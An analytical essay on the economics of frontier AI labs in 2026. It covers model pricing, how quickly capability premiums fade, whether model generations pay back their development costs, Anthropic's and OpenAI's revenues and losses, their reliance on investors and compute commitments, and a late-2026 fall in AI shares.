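Many customers should find that last bargain hard to refuse, and some have clearly taken it. Others still bought the expensive models, probably because average scores don't show how well a model handles the hardest work. A model that does 84 per cent as well on an index may fail completely at the hardest 10 per cent of a company's programming work. If that work would otherwise take engineers a week, even a very high token price is small compared with their wages. But list prices don't show how many customers are in this position, and price cuts and contract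 discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

The premium for a given capability doesn't last long. In November 2026, two to three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A customer who found Astra good enough could switch to Sol and save about 85 per cent. To earn as much from that customer, OpenAI would need to sell them about 6.7 times as many tasks or persuade them to move up to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

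This fits both views of demand, because satisfied customers can easily spend less, and a lab that wants to charge high prices has to produce something better.

### Whether a generation of models pays for itself

A lab's yearly profit can be a misleading measure of whether its models make money. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model, which earns $2 billion the next year after running costs. That same year, the lab also spends $4 billion developing a successor, so it reports a $2 billion loss even though the first model earned back twice its development cost. It is fairer to compare each year's earnings with the previous year's development costs.

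Anthropic passes that test easily. In 2025 it spent about $7 billion on everything except inference. In the first half of 2026 alone, it earned almost twice that, about $13.9 billion, after the cost of serving customers. OpenAI did less well. If it spent $6.4 billion of its 2025 revenue on inference, it had about $6.7 billion left. That would pay for the $5 billion of R&D compute it used in 2024 and leave $1.7 billion, probably not enough to cover that year's salaries, marketing and other costs.

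The comparison is too favorable to both companies, because models lose customers within months. Some of the revenue in 2026 came from models that the labs developed that same year. A stricter test is whether revenue covers current spending, including spending on the next generation of models.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
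| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, but lost $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its margin was 15 per cent, down from 19.

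OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, well over its revenue. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites Wall Street Journal figures showing a loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 109 per cent of revenue. That was down from 150 per cent in the second quarter, because revenue grew faster than the loss. Even so, OpenAI's annualised revenue did not reach $50 billion, the amount it planned to spend on compute alone in 2026, until that autumn.

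Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't strictly comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. But this accounting difference can't explain a gap of more than $10 billion in quarterly losses. The best evidence that more capable models pay off financially comes from Anthropic over a few quarters, and OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, hasn't yet matched those results.

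### Investors' money

OpenAI's loss equals 109 per cent of its revenue, so it spends $2.09 for every dollar it earns. Investors or its existing cash supply the other $1.09. If the outside money ran out, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by about half even if it kept every customer. A method twice as efficient could then give it the same effective compute from half the chips, so its capability would hold up, but chipmakers would lose half of OpenAI's business.

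This is the weakest part of the returns-to-capability view. Labs can keep turning efficiency gains into better models for years without earning enough from them, as long as investors expect higher returns later. An outsider couldn't tell from compute spending alone whether a lab earns enough from its models or relies on patient investors. Spending that depends on investors can also stop much faster, because a few investors can change their minds in a week, while millions of customers usually leave gradually.

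Anthropic has more protection. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so customers rather than investors had paid for most of its growth. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November the company had committed $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030.

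Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at the cost of AI and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which many were disappointed by the savings. If revenue growth stalled, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the compute, even without demand for it.

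Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If a supplier lends a lab $10 billion and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of demand before any user of AI has paid for it. The lab may well repay the loan from later sales, but until then the order is better evidence of the supplier's confidence than of customers' demand.

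### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

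The fall in tech stocks does not prove that people want less computing. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), listed investors' worries as financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Slower construction would limit the supply of compute, not the demand for it. Anthropic had just spent a quarter paying extra for capacity, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors in the summer that Amazon would be short of capacity through 2027. But Amazon sells computing power, and Tunguz found that the open-market rental price of Nvidia's B200 chips was flat in August, so the shortage may have been less severe than sellers claimed.

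The fall matters more for what labs can afford. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off selling shares to the public until 2027. To raise $50 billion at that valuation, it would have to sell 4 per cent of the company. If the valuation fell by a quarter, it would have to sell 5.3 per cent, which its existing owners could easily bear. The danger is that investors refuse to invest more at any price the owners would accept.

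The change may affect companies sooner if they borrow to build data centres. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's future capacity is conditional or can be cancelled, in some cases because the supplier still has to raise the money to build it. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can also cancel their two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice.
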